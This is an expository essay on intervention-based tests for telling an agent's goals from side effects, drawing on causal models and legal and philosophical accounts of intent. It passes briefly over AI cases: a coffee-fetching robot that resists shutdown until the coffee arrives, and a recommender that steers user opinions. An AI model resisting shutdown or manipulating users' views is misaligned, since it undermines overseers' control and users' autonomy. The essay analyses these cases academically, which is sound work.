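# Difference-making tests for an agent's goals: finding what an action is done for by intervening on its consequences

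## Goals, side effects and interventions

A difference-making test for goals is a way to find out which of an action's effects the agent acts to bring about. Nearly every action has several effects, and observing them does not show which one the agent wanted. Someone who lights a fire, for example, gets heat, light and smoke. To find out which of these the person wants, an investigator changes how one of them depends on lighting the fire, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the person still lights fires. The method addresses a question from the philosophy of action with tools drawn mostly from the theory of causation.

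The modern form of the question goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). As Compagno recounts in *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (2024), Anscombe held that "why?" can have two kinds of answer. If someone asks why there is a fire in the hearth, we can answer "because a match touched dry kindling" or "so that the room will warm up". Both answers can be true of the same fire, but a complete account of how the match lit the kindling would not settle whether the second is true.

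An *outcome* is any state of affairs that an action may bring about, prevent or leave unchanged, such as a warm room or a smoky one. A *goal* is an outcome that the agent acts for. A *side effect* is an outcome that the action causes but that the agent does not act for, whether or not the agent foresees it. A *background cause* influences the agent's behaviour but is not something the agent acts for. For example, growing up in a house with an open hearth may make a person quicker to light a fire. The *action-outcome link* is how the outcome depends on what the agent does. The agent's *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on observations, such as "light the fire whenever the room feels cold".

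A goal in this sense need not be something the agent wants for its own sake. Suppose the person warms the room only so that a baby will sleep. Warmth is then a means, but it still counts as a goal, because the person lights the fire for the sake of it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) treats a robot built to fetch coffee in the same way. The robot gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee arrives. On the paper's account, it intends each of these steps, since it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway.

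### Regular effects and foreseen effects

Side effects can follow an action as reliably as its goal does, so reliability alone can't identify the goal. A wood fire, for example, gives off smoke about as reliably as heat. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inference about ends. A person who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets coffee, becomes one coin poorer and uses up some water and electricity every time. Perfect knowledge of the machine would reveal more effects without showing which one the person wanted.

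His other example shows several ways to misidentify a goal. Practising a sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer; it also wins some of them medals. An observer who thinks a runner trains to be fit may have stopped too early in the chain, if the runner wants a long life, or gone too far along it, if the runner only wants to be thinner. The observer may also have picked the wrong branch, if the runner wants medals. Counting means as goals makes the first mistake less serious, because a runner who trains to live longer by being fit has both as goals. But fitness is still a side effect for the other two runners. It lies downstream of the goal for the one who only wants to be thinner, and on a separate branch for the one who wants medals.

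An agent can't act for the sake of an effect it could not foresee, but foresight does not separate goals from side effects. Compagno illustrates the first point with Gavrilo Princip, whose shots in Sarajevo set off the First World War. Princip could not have known that the war would end with the Treaty of Versailles, so he cannot have fired in order to bring the treaty about. For the second point, Compagno imagines that cigarettes have two measurable effects that always occur together, a rise in a molecule associated with pleasure in the brain and an increase in lung damage. Reasoning forwards from the action does not show which effect the smoking is for, because both the pleasure and the damage would stop if the smoker quit. Reasoning backwards from the effects does show it, because the smoker would quit if cigarettes no longer gave any pleasure but would carry on if they no longer damaged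 the lungs. The lung damage is therefore a side effect, even though the smoker knows about it.

The example is simplified. A real smoker with a strong habit might go on for some time with cigarettes that gave no pleasure at all, and Compagno stipulates the smoker's reactions, whereas an experimenter would have to measure them. But the example does establish the form of the evidence. A goal differs from a foreseen cost in how the behaviour would respond to a change in each.

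Other writers also treat some foreseen harms as unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss an agent who saves five people but causes one death, and they treat the death as an unintended side effect. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage standing if the insurers were going to pay him anyway, but he would still burn it if the car were going to be wrecked anyway, so the payout is his goal and the loss of the car is a side effect.

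The law sometimes counts side effects as intended. Direct intent covers only outcomes the agent desires, but lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what the agent directly intends. By that standard, Bob intended to destroy the car. A court deciding what Bob must answer for has good reason to include a loss he knew he would cause. But explaining the fire, or predicting whether Bob would have held back had Alice parked elsewhere, requires the narrower notion of direct intent, which is what the word "goal" refers to.

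### Difference-making and Woodward's interventions

An onlooker who wants to find out whether the person lights fires for heat or for light could keep a diary of the fires. Over a year, it would probably show that the fires fall on dark evenings. Those are mostly winter evenings, and so also cold ones, which means the diary fits both hypotheses. Compagno suggests comparing fires under different light conditions independently of the temperature of the room. This is sound advice, but the weather does not often make the comparison possible.

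Statisticians know the difficulty from ordinary causal questions. *Final models*, a 2023 preprint by Compagno, uses the example that days with high ice cream sales also have many shark attacks, because hot weather brings out both ice cream buyers and swimmers. Handing out free ice cream all year would not raise the number of attacks. The probability of an attack when one *observes* high sales therefore differs from the probability when one *makes* sales high. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first as P(attack | high sales) and the second as P(attack | do(high sales)).

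The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this contrast. According to *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017), the account's central commitment is that one variable is causally related to another whenever some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. This relation, called *difference-making*, does not require the change to appear under every intervention or in all circumstances.

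The test depends on what counts as an intervention, which is roughly a change from outside that can affect the result only through the variable it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, which the fire can illustrate. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the fire's heat makes a difference to whether the person lights it, and fits a hood that carries the warm air outside but leaves the flames in view.

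1. The intervention must take over completely from the usual causes of the variable. With the hood in place, the hood alone settles whether the fire warms the room, and dry or damp wood no longer matters.
2. It must not affect the result by a route that bypasses the variable. A hood that made the hearth awkward to reach would discourage fires for a reason that has nothing to do with heat.
3. Nothing that influences the result by another route may bring the intervention about. The experimenter must not fit the hood only in weeks when the person is short of firewood.
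4. Any other causes of the result must stay as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from the intervention through the variable to the result. The light of the flames and the price of wood have to be what they were before.

The encyclopedia's example of a violation of the second condition is a drug trial. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their disease, but being treated makes them feel cared for, and more of them recover. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the experimenter chose freely who took it. Giving the drug does not count as an intervention on the drug's action, because it affected recovery by a path that did not run through the drug. A hood that hides the flames as well as drawing off the heat has the same fault. If the person stops lighting fires, the experimenter cannot tell whether the loss of the heat or the loss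 of the sight of the flames was responsible.

Critics have long objected that such accounts of causation are circular, since intervening on something means causing it to change. Defenders concede that the account does not reduce causation to anything else, but reply that an experimenter can check the four conditions without already knowing whether the variable affects the result, which is what the experiment has to find out. Much the same reply works for goals. The experimenter needs to know a good deal about hearths, hoods and warm air, but need not know beforehand what the person wants from the fire.

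### The fire in equations

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable the model explains. Each equation gives its variable's value in terms of the variable's direct causes. Other variables get their values from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the connection and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. An intervention on the flame replaces its equation with a fixed value and keeps the other equations, as if someone had poured kerosene into the grill and lit a low fire with a match. This doesn't affect the flame's causes, so with the knob on high the gas level is still high. It does affect the flame's effects, so the meat comes out rare instead of well done.

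We can model the hearth with three equations. Let Lit be 1 if the person lights the fire, Heat be 1 if the fire provides heat, and Light be 1 if it provides light. Each is 0 otherwise. The numbers in the equations are invented for illustration and measure what each thing is worth to the person on a single scale.

- Heat = Lit
- Light = Lit
- Net worth = (4 × Heat) + (1 × Light) − (3 × Lit)

To the person, heat is worth 4, light is worth 1, and the wood and trouble a fire takes are worth −3. The person is indifferent to smoke, so it is worth 0. The person's policy is to light the fire whenever its total value is greater than 0, the value of an unlit hearth. An ordinary fire is worth 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, so the person lights it.

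The hood carries out the intervention do(Heat = 0), which replaces the first equation with Heat = 0, whatever the person does. A fire now brings only its light and its cost, 1 − 3 = −2, and the person stops. A solid iron stove door that lets the warmth through could carry out the intervention do(Light = 0). This leaves 4 − 3 = 1, and the person carries on.

| Situation | Heat | Light | Cost | Net worth of lighting | Does the person light the fire? |
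|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fire | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Yes |
| Fire without heat | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 | No |
| Fire without light | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | Yes |
| Fire without smoke | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 | Yes |

This use of the method is odd because heat, in the model, is an effect of lighting the fire, and intervening on an effect should not change its cause. If someone secretly fits the hood after the fire is lit, it comes too late to affect the decision. Compagno takes this as a sign that the relation between an action and its end is not causal, and he represents it by adding a separate "want" label to the causal model. In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) argue against the obvious alternative of adding the person's intention as another variable. Heat would then influence the intention, the intention would influence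 the lighting, and the lighting would produce the heat, forming a loop that standard causal models do not allow.

The loop is a serious problem if the difference-maker is the heat itself, which arrives only after the decision, but it need not arise if the difference-maker is the action-outcome link. Whether a fire in this hearth would warm the room is settled before anyone strikes a match, so a person who knows about it can take it into account. Ward and colleagues use this approach, defining intent by how the agent would adapt its behaviour to changes in its environment. These changes can also be partial. Besides fixing a variable at a value, one can replace its equation, which Compagno and Zennaro call a mechanism change. For example, a draughty chimney that lost half the warmth would change Heat = Lit to Heat = ½ × Lit, and heat would then add 2 to the worth of a fire instead of 4.

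The claim to examine is that an outcome is a goal of an action when interventions on its link to the action systematically change what the agent does. The change must be systematic because a single unlit hearth proves little, since the person may have been tired or out of matches. If the fires stop when the hood goes on and start again when it comes off, week after week, chance and mood become poor explanations. The experimenter can stop the fire from heating the room (the removal test) or keep the room warm whether or not there is a fire (the guarantee test). Light is a problem for the claim. It is worth 1 to the person, who counts it in the fire's favour, yet removing only the light doesn't change when the person lights fires, and neither does removing only the smoke.

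## Testing whether behaviour follows the link between action and outcome

Philosophers connected purpose with the action-outcome link well before anyone put the idea into equations. Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), a book-length attack on behaviourist psychology, held that purposive behaviour occurs because it is required for the goal. Larry Wright took up the idea in 1972 and again in 1976, and loosened it. "Required" is a strong word: someone with an electric heater in the corner doesn't need a fire to warm the room, but may still light one for the warmth. Wright's version needs only a tendency. As Koons (1998) states the formula, which he attributes to both Taylor and Wright, a state B occurs for the sake of a state G when two conditions hold:

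1. B tends to bring G about.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring G about.

Earlier accounts had no condition like the second. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) studied behaviour by examining an object's output and its relation to the surroundings. It counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed at a final state in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, such as a homing torpedo reaching a ship.

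The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections to accounts of this kind. First, the goal object may not exist. A prospector may dig for gold in ground that has none, and then there is no gold for him to end up in any relation to. Second, the same behaviour can fit several goals. When a prospector strikes gold, his digging has also reached bedrock and made a deep hole.

Wright's second condition, that the action is done because it tends to produce the goal, answers the objection about several goals. Digging tends to produce both holes and gold, so both meet the first condition. But if the prospector digs because digging turns up gold, and not because it makes holes, only gold meets the second.

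The absent goal object is a harder problem for Wright's formula. The word "tends" helps a little, since an action can tend to produce a result without producing it on a given occasion. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) makes a similar point about functions. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so explaining a thing by its end does not require a future event to cause an earlier one. But digging in barren ground does not tend to turn up gold, and some people pursue goals that are impossible everywhere, as critics of Wright pointed out. These people act on a belief about the link between action and outcome, and Wright's formula does not mention belief.

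### Turning "because" into an experiment

Woodward's account of causation suggests a way to test whether the "because" in Wright's formula is true. The action-outcome link is B's tendency to bring about G. If the agent does B because of that link, some intervention on the link should change what the agent does. The experimenter therefore changes the link, lets the agent know about the change, and sees whether the agent's policy changes.

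The test works only if the agent knows that the link has changed. A person who has not noticed the hood over the hearth will go on lighting fires, and this is no evidence that heat doesn't matter to them. A geologist can test the prospector by convincing him that this valley has no gold, without having to put gold in the ground. If he packs up and starts digging in the next valley, he was digging for gold. But the geologist has to be careful, because the news can change more than the prospector's belief about whether digging here will lead to gold.

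Reading "because" in this way also separates present purposes from old ones. The psychologist B. F. Skinner claimed that operant behaviour, behaviour shaped by its past consequences, is "essentially the field of purpose". Ringen, in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976), found limited support for this claim in Taylor's analysis, although Taylor opposed behaviourism. Suppose years of warm fires have given someone the habit of lighting one at six o'clock. The habit exists because fires tended to warm the room, so in a sense Wright's second condition holds. But if the person learns about the hood and months later still lights a fire at six o'clock, warmth explains how the habit began but not what today's fire is for.

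*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on the same idea. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price, whereas the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and water would get past.

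Someone who recorded only what the firm and the rock actually do would miss this difference. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier definition, on which a system is an agent if an objective compactly describes its behaviour. The rock may count as an agent under that definition, because its behaviour fits the objective of blocking the pipe.

A marble in a bowl is a harder case, because the marble does respond to changes. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that later behavioural accounts relied on two signs of a goal. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it makes up for disturbances. The marble's behaviour is both, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when someone knocks it away. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed further conditions to exclude such cases,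 but Bedau found a counterexample to each one he considered. For instance, requiring two independent restoring forces excludes an ordinary pendulum but admits a steel one with a magnet underneath.

A test that looks for changes in policy excludes the marble more simply. The marble's path varies, but its rule is always to roll downhill. If someone glues a ledge halfway down the bowl, so that rolling downhill no longer takes the marble to the bottom, the marble still rolls downhill and stops on the ledge. A thermostat already on the wall also has a fixed rule, so it fails too. This test is narrower than Bedau's criterion. He counts the kidneys and muscles that keep mammals' blood at about 90% water as a goal-directed system, but a kidney would not change its rule if removing water began to have the opposite effect.

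### The mouse on the ice

To draw an arrow from a link to a policy, we need variables that represent links and policies. Kenton and colleagues use a *mechanised* causal model, which gives every ordinary variable a partner called its *mechanism variable*. The mechanism variable determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. For Heat, the mechanism is the equation Heat = Lit, which the hood changes to Heat = 0. For Lit, the mechanism is the person's policy. An arrow from the mechanism of Heat to the mechanism of Lit means that the policy depends on how a fire affects the room's heat.

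This arrow runs from the rule for how fires heat the room to the rule for when to light them, not from the heat to the lighting, so it does not create the loop that troubled Compagno and Zennaro. Kenton and colleagues allow no loops among the ordinary variables but allow them among the mechanisms, since two players in a game may each adapt to the other's policy.

The model also makes precise what it means to let the agent know about an intervention. An experimenter might put a mouse into the same small maze again and again, where it can learn only from earlier rounds. If the experimenter changes something in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse cannot adapt. This is an intervention on an ordinary variable. Making the change in every round is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can learn about it. To find the mouse's policy, the experimenter likewise has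 to watch many rounds after its behaviour has settled.

The maze in Kenton and colleagues' example has three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite square with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Getting the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, and missing it is worth 0.

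If the mouse chooses right, it can succeed in two ways. It can keep its footing and find the cheese on the right, or slip and find the cheese on the left:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, it needs to keep its footing with the cheese on the left, or slip with the cheese on the right:

(0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30

The mouse therefore goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1. This swaps the chances of getting cheese by going left and by going right, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. Its change of direction is the evidence for an arrow from the mechanism of getting cheese to the mechanism of the decision. With the cheese back in its original position, making the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four also reverses the choice, because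 the mouse is then more likely to land on the right if it aims left.

| Chance of keeping its footing | Chance the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If p is the chance that the mouse keeps its footing and q the chance that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of choosing right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is positive when p and q are both above or both below one half, negative when one is above and the other below, and zero when either is exactly one half. An experimenter who only lowered q from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change in the mouse's choice, because q stays above one half.

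Kenton and colleagues use a leave-one-out procedure to find all the arrows in a model. To test whether one variable acts directly on another, the experimenter fixes all the remaining variables, changes the first and watches the second, then repeats this with the remaining variables fixed at other values. If the second variable changes under any of these settings, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second.

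The repetition solves the puzzle about light in the hearth example. Light is worth 1 to the person, but taking it away from an ordinary fire does not stop the person lighting one. If the chimney loses a quarter of the heat, however, heat is worth 3 instead of 4. A fire with light is then worth 3 + 1 − 3 = 1, and the person lights it. Without light, it is worth 3 − 3 = 0, no better than an unlit hearth, so the person does not light it. Light therefore makes a difference in some circumstances, while smoke, which is worth 0 to the person, never does.

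An arrow into the policy does not by itself show that the person acts for the sake of something. The price of firewood would have an arrow if the person lit fewer fires when wood was expensive, but the price is not an outcome of lighting a fire. Smoke would also have an arrow if the person hated it, because they would light more fires once a filter removed it. The experimenter therefore has to check the direction of the change, which here shows that smoke is a reason against lighting a fire.

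### Separating ends from means

Two arrows lead to the mouse's policy, one from the mechanism of its position and one from the mechanism of getting the cheese. The mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese, and Kenton and colleagues show this with a further intervention that breaks the link between the two. For example, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. Once the mouse has learned this, the experimenter changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that wanted to be in the right place only to get cheese no longer adapts to the change, whereas one that liked the right-hand square itself still would.

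The same test works for a person who lights fires to warm a room so that a baby will sleep. Suppose the baby begins to sleep soundly at any temperature. If the person wanted warmth only for the baby's sake, they stop lighting fires, so fitting a hood that keeps the heat out of the room no longer changes what they do. If they also enjoy the warmth, they keep lighting fires until the hood is fitted. Warmth was a goal in both cases, but the person wanted it for its own sake only in the second.

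A further test checks whether the agent is responding to the effects of its action at all. The experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting anything, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does, and then moves the cheese. Neither choice now gains the mouse anything, so a mouse that chooses for the sake of cheese has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves. If it still turned towards the side with the cheese, that would suggest something like a reflex set off by the smell.

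Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if it remains under the first cut but disappears under the second. They use terminal arrows to label the ordinary variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something the agent values for itself, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable.

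These labels depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the readings makes the thermometer the utility, while leaving out only the blueprint makes it the decision. Likewise, a model of the hearth that left out the baby would label warmth as something the person wants for itself. So the extra cut can show that an outcome matters apart from its consequences in the model, but not that it matters apart from all its consequences.

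### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and utilities, including which of them belong to the same agent.

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility in it. This excludes agents with a shared utility, such as a person and a robot assistant that both want the same result, whom the procedure would merge into one agent. It also excludes an agent whose decision does not affect its own utility except through another agent's response. The procedure would label that agent's decision as chance.
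2. Every agent makes the best choice available, given what the others do, in every situation that the interventions create. This excludes agents who have not heard about a change, who act from habit, or who settle for something good enough.
3. Agents choose between equally good policies in a fixed order of preference. This excludes an agent who switches between them on a whim.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. This excludes, for example, a chimney damper that the model treats as a plain physical part while a caretaker keeps resetting it to suit the household.
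5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, as long as chance plays no part. This excludes links that nobody can change so freely. A hood can stop a fire from heating the room, for example, but it can't make the fire cool it.

The proof shows why each assumption is needed. When a decision affects a utility, the fifth assumption lets the experimenter make every variable between them copy the one before it. For the mouse, this means a dry floor and cheese that is certain to be on the right. The second assumption implies that the mouse goes right. If the experimenter then makes the cheese certain to be on the left, the mouse must go left, so the arrow appears. The third assumption is needed when the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, because all policies are then equally good, and a mouse that switched between them at random would seem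 to be responding to the cheese. The fourth prevents the procedure from labelling other variables as decisions, and the first lets it match decisions and utilities to the right agents.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the troublesome one and call the others "more benign", which may be right for a game on paper. In experiments on real people and animals, the second and fifth look harder to meet, because nobody chooses perfectly in every situation and few links can be changed at will. Weaker conditions are enough if the aim is only to avoid missing a decision. The model has to include the utility or something on the way to it, and the agent has to care about it enough for it to shape behaviour. The experimenter also needs interventions that change which policy is best, and the agent has to be able to respond to them. Under these conditions the procedure finds the decision,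 but it may also label other things as decisions.

A correct diagram of decisions and utilities can still fail to show that a policy adapts to a particular outcome. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. The model bases its predictions on the user's original opinions. In the diagram, the user's later opinions do not affect the predicted clicks, so earlier researchers concluded that the system had no incentive to change those opinions. But if engineers built the model from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to the content would change the data, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues argue that, on this interpretation, the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. They would trust the simpler diagram only if decision mechanisms were the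 only ones that depended on other mechanisms.

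## Removing an effect and guaranteeing it: two versions of the test

Someone might decide not to light a fire for warmth on learning that the room will stay cold even if the fire burns, because there is a hood over the hearth. They might also decide against it on learning that the central heating is about to come on, so the room will be warm with or without a fire. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, held that remarks of both kinds contradict an intention. When a person does P in order that Q should happen, we can object "But Q won't happen, even if you do P", or that Q will happen whether the person does P or not.

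The hood carries out the removal test by setting Heat to 0, and the central heating carries out the guarantee test by setting it to 1. In both cases the fire no longer affects how warm the room is, but the hood leaves the person cold, while the heating gives them the warmth they wanted. The same invented figures as before (4 for heat, 1 for light and −3 for making a fire) show what the person does in each case.

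| Situation | Worth of lighting | Worth of not lighting | Does the person light the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| A hood removes the heat | −2 | 0 | No |
| Central heating guarantees the heat | 2 | 4 | No |
| A stove door removes the light | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Lamps guarantee the light | 2 | 1 | Yes |

The two tests agree here because the worths of the outcomes add up. On an ordinary evening, lighting the fire is worth 2 more than not lighting it, and heat contributes 4 to that difference. The hood subtracts 4 from the worth of lighting it, and the central heating adds 4 to the worth of not lighting it, so in either case lighting it is worth 2 less than not lighting it. The tests can disagree if the worth of one outcome depends on another outcome, or if warmth is only a condition for acting on some other reason.

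Compagno proposes a guarantee test for the fireplace: watch whether people light fires in summer, when the room is already warm. If they do, they don't light them for heat. But summer evenings are also bright, so someone who leaves the hearth unlit in July may not need the fire for either heat or light. Central heating on a dark December evening would guarantee heat but not light.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test from legal theory that resembles the removal test. Under the legal test, an agent intends those effects whose absence would make the action a failure in the agent's own eyes. Someone who lights a fire for warmth would consider it a failure if the room stayed cold, but not if the fire gave off no smoke. The legal test depends on how the agent would judge the action after the effect failed to occur, whereas the removal test depends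 on whether the agent would act at all if it knew beforehand that the effect would not occur.

### What "no impact" leaves open

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* begins with a rough statement that covers both tests: an agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have acted had the action "had no impact" on whether the outcome occurred. A fire has no impact on the warmth of the room if there is a hood over it or if the central heating is on.

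One of the paper's examples combines the two versions in a single sentence. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is going to have lunch. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the bomb might make no difference to whether Rufus lives, either because he is about to die of a heart attack or because he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. The heart attack guarantees the death and the vest removes it, so Louis gets his inheritance only in the first case.

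Their formal definition uses the guarantee. It assumes that the agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, assigns a utility to each, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility (EU). Suppose the agent does a, and let the reference set be the alternative actions with which we compare it. The agent intends to influence a variable by doing a if the variable belongs to some set O that meets two conditions:

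1. For some alternative a′ in the reference set, EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with every variable in O held at the value a would give it).
2. No smaller set contained in O satisfies the first condition.

The sign ≤ means a tie is enough. Once the variables in O have the values the agent was after, some other action is at least as good, and the agent has no further motive for doing a. The second condition excludes variables that don't help motivate the action. Without it, we could add the smoke to any set that contained the heat, and the person would count as lighting the fire for the sake of smoke.

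### The definition step by step

Ward and colleagues keep this structure but apply it to policies instead of single actions, and to particular outcomes instead of whole variables. To test whether an agent brings about an outcome intentionally, we proceed as follows.

1. Take an alternative policy from the reference set. For the fire, this is to leave the hearth unlit.
2. Take a set of outcomes that includes the one in question, and hold each of them at the value that the chosen policy gives it, even though the agent now follows the alternative. The hearth is unlit, for example, but the room is as warm as if there were a fire.
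3. Compare the expected utility of the chosen policy, in the world as it is, with that of the alternative in this altered world. If the alternative does at least as well, the set passes.
4. Check that no smaller set of outcomes would pass.
5. Check that the outcomes need to be held in all of the circumstances in which we held them.

A *circumstance* in the last step is a full specification of everything the model takes from outside, such as the weather. It matters only when the agent is uncertain, so we can ignore it in the fire example, where lighting the fire is worth 2. If we guarantee only the heat, an unlit hearth is worth 4, which is more than the 2 from lighting it, so heat passes. If we guarantee only the light, an unlit hearth is worth 1, so light fails. If we guarantee both, an unlit hearth is worth 5, but that set is not minimal because heat alone is enough. The person therefore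 lights the fire for heat and not for light.

This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' result that light influences the person's policy. But their leave-one-out procedure tests whether light makes a difference in at least one situation, while Ward and colleagues' definition concerns the reasons for acting in the situation at hand. With the chimney that loses a quarter of the heat, a fire is worth only 1. Guaranteeing the light alone now makes an unlit hearth worth 1 too. Because the two are tied, light passes the test by itself, as does heat, so the person lights the fire for both.

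Bob's garage works the same way. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −4, and he doesn't care about Alice's car. Burning the garage is then worth 6 and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the insurers were going to pay anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 10, more than burning it, so the payout is a goal. If the car were going to burn anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, less than burning it, so the loss of the car is a side effect. It would still be a side effect if Bob regretted it. If losing the car were worth −1 to him, burning the garage would be worth 5, and leaving it alone when the car was going to burn anyway would be worth −1, so he would still burn it.

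Both means and ends pass the test, and courts have taken a similar view of intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, although he wanted the corruption only as a means of exposing it.

Holding an outcome fixed without its usual cause can require assigning a utility to an impossible situation. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, considers an owner who bombs his own plane for the insurance. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, a day's shopping instead is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth some negative amount, k. Bombing the plane is then worth 100 + k. Shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 101, more than bombing, so the payout is a goal. Shopping with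 the deaths guaranteed is worth only 1 + k, less than bombing, so the deaths are not a goal. But 101 is the utility of a payout without an explosion, which cannot happen in the model. Ashton doubts that such a utility makes sense and suspects that it may contain hidden causal information.

This worry is not very serious for an insurance payout, since insurers do sometimes pay by mistake. It is more serious for outcomes that are hard to separate even in imagination. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley heading for five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop of track where one person is standing, and only the collision with that person will stop it from hitting the five. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends the collision but not the death, because a guaranteed collision would save the five without anyone pulling the lever,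 while a guaranteed death would not. If a single variable stands for being hit and killed, the agent intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard the second model as the right one for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. The answer therefore depends on how finely the agent, or whoever draws up the model, divides the outcomes.

### Reasons that work only together

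A test that guarantees one outcome at a time can miss every goal the agent has. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives money to charity to help people, to seem good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to donate. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about.

Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3. Donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3, whatever else is guaranteed, because it brings her all three benefits. If it brought her only one, it would be worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she would keep the money, as the example requires.

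| What Alice will get in any case | Worth of donating | Worth of keeping the money | Does she donate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| The newsletter | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Any one benefit | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Any two benefits | 3 | 4 | No |
| All three benefits | 3 | 6 | No |

Guaranteeing any one effect does not stop the donation, but guaranteeing any two of the three benefits does. There are therefore three minimal sets: helping people and seeming good; helping people and the tax deduction; and seeming good and the tax deduction. Each benefit belongs to two of these sets, so each is a goal. The newsletter belongs to none of them, because adding it to a pair makes the set larger than necessary, and adding it to a single benefit leaves the worth of keeping the money at 2, which is not enough to stop the donation.

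Under this definition, Alice intends each of the three benefits and any two of them together, but, oddly, she does not intend all three together, because the full set is not minimal. A minimal set is best read as a way to find the individual goals, not as a list of everything the agent had in mind.

The size of the minimal sets depends on how far the action's benefits exceed its cost. If the donation cost Alice 5, its net value to her would be only 1, and guaranteeing any one benefit would stop her from donating. If it cost 1, its net value would be 5, and she would stop only if all three benefits were guaranteed.

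### When the result depends on luck

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to influence a variable doesn't determine which value the agent wants. They give the example of a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else can save him from cancer. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The doctor intended to influence whether the patient lived, but did not intend his death.

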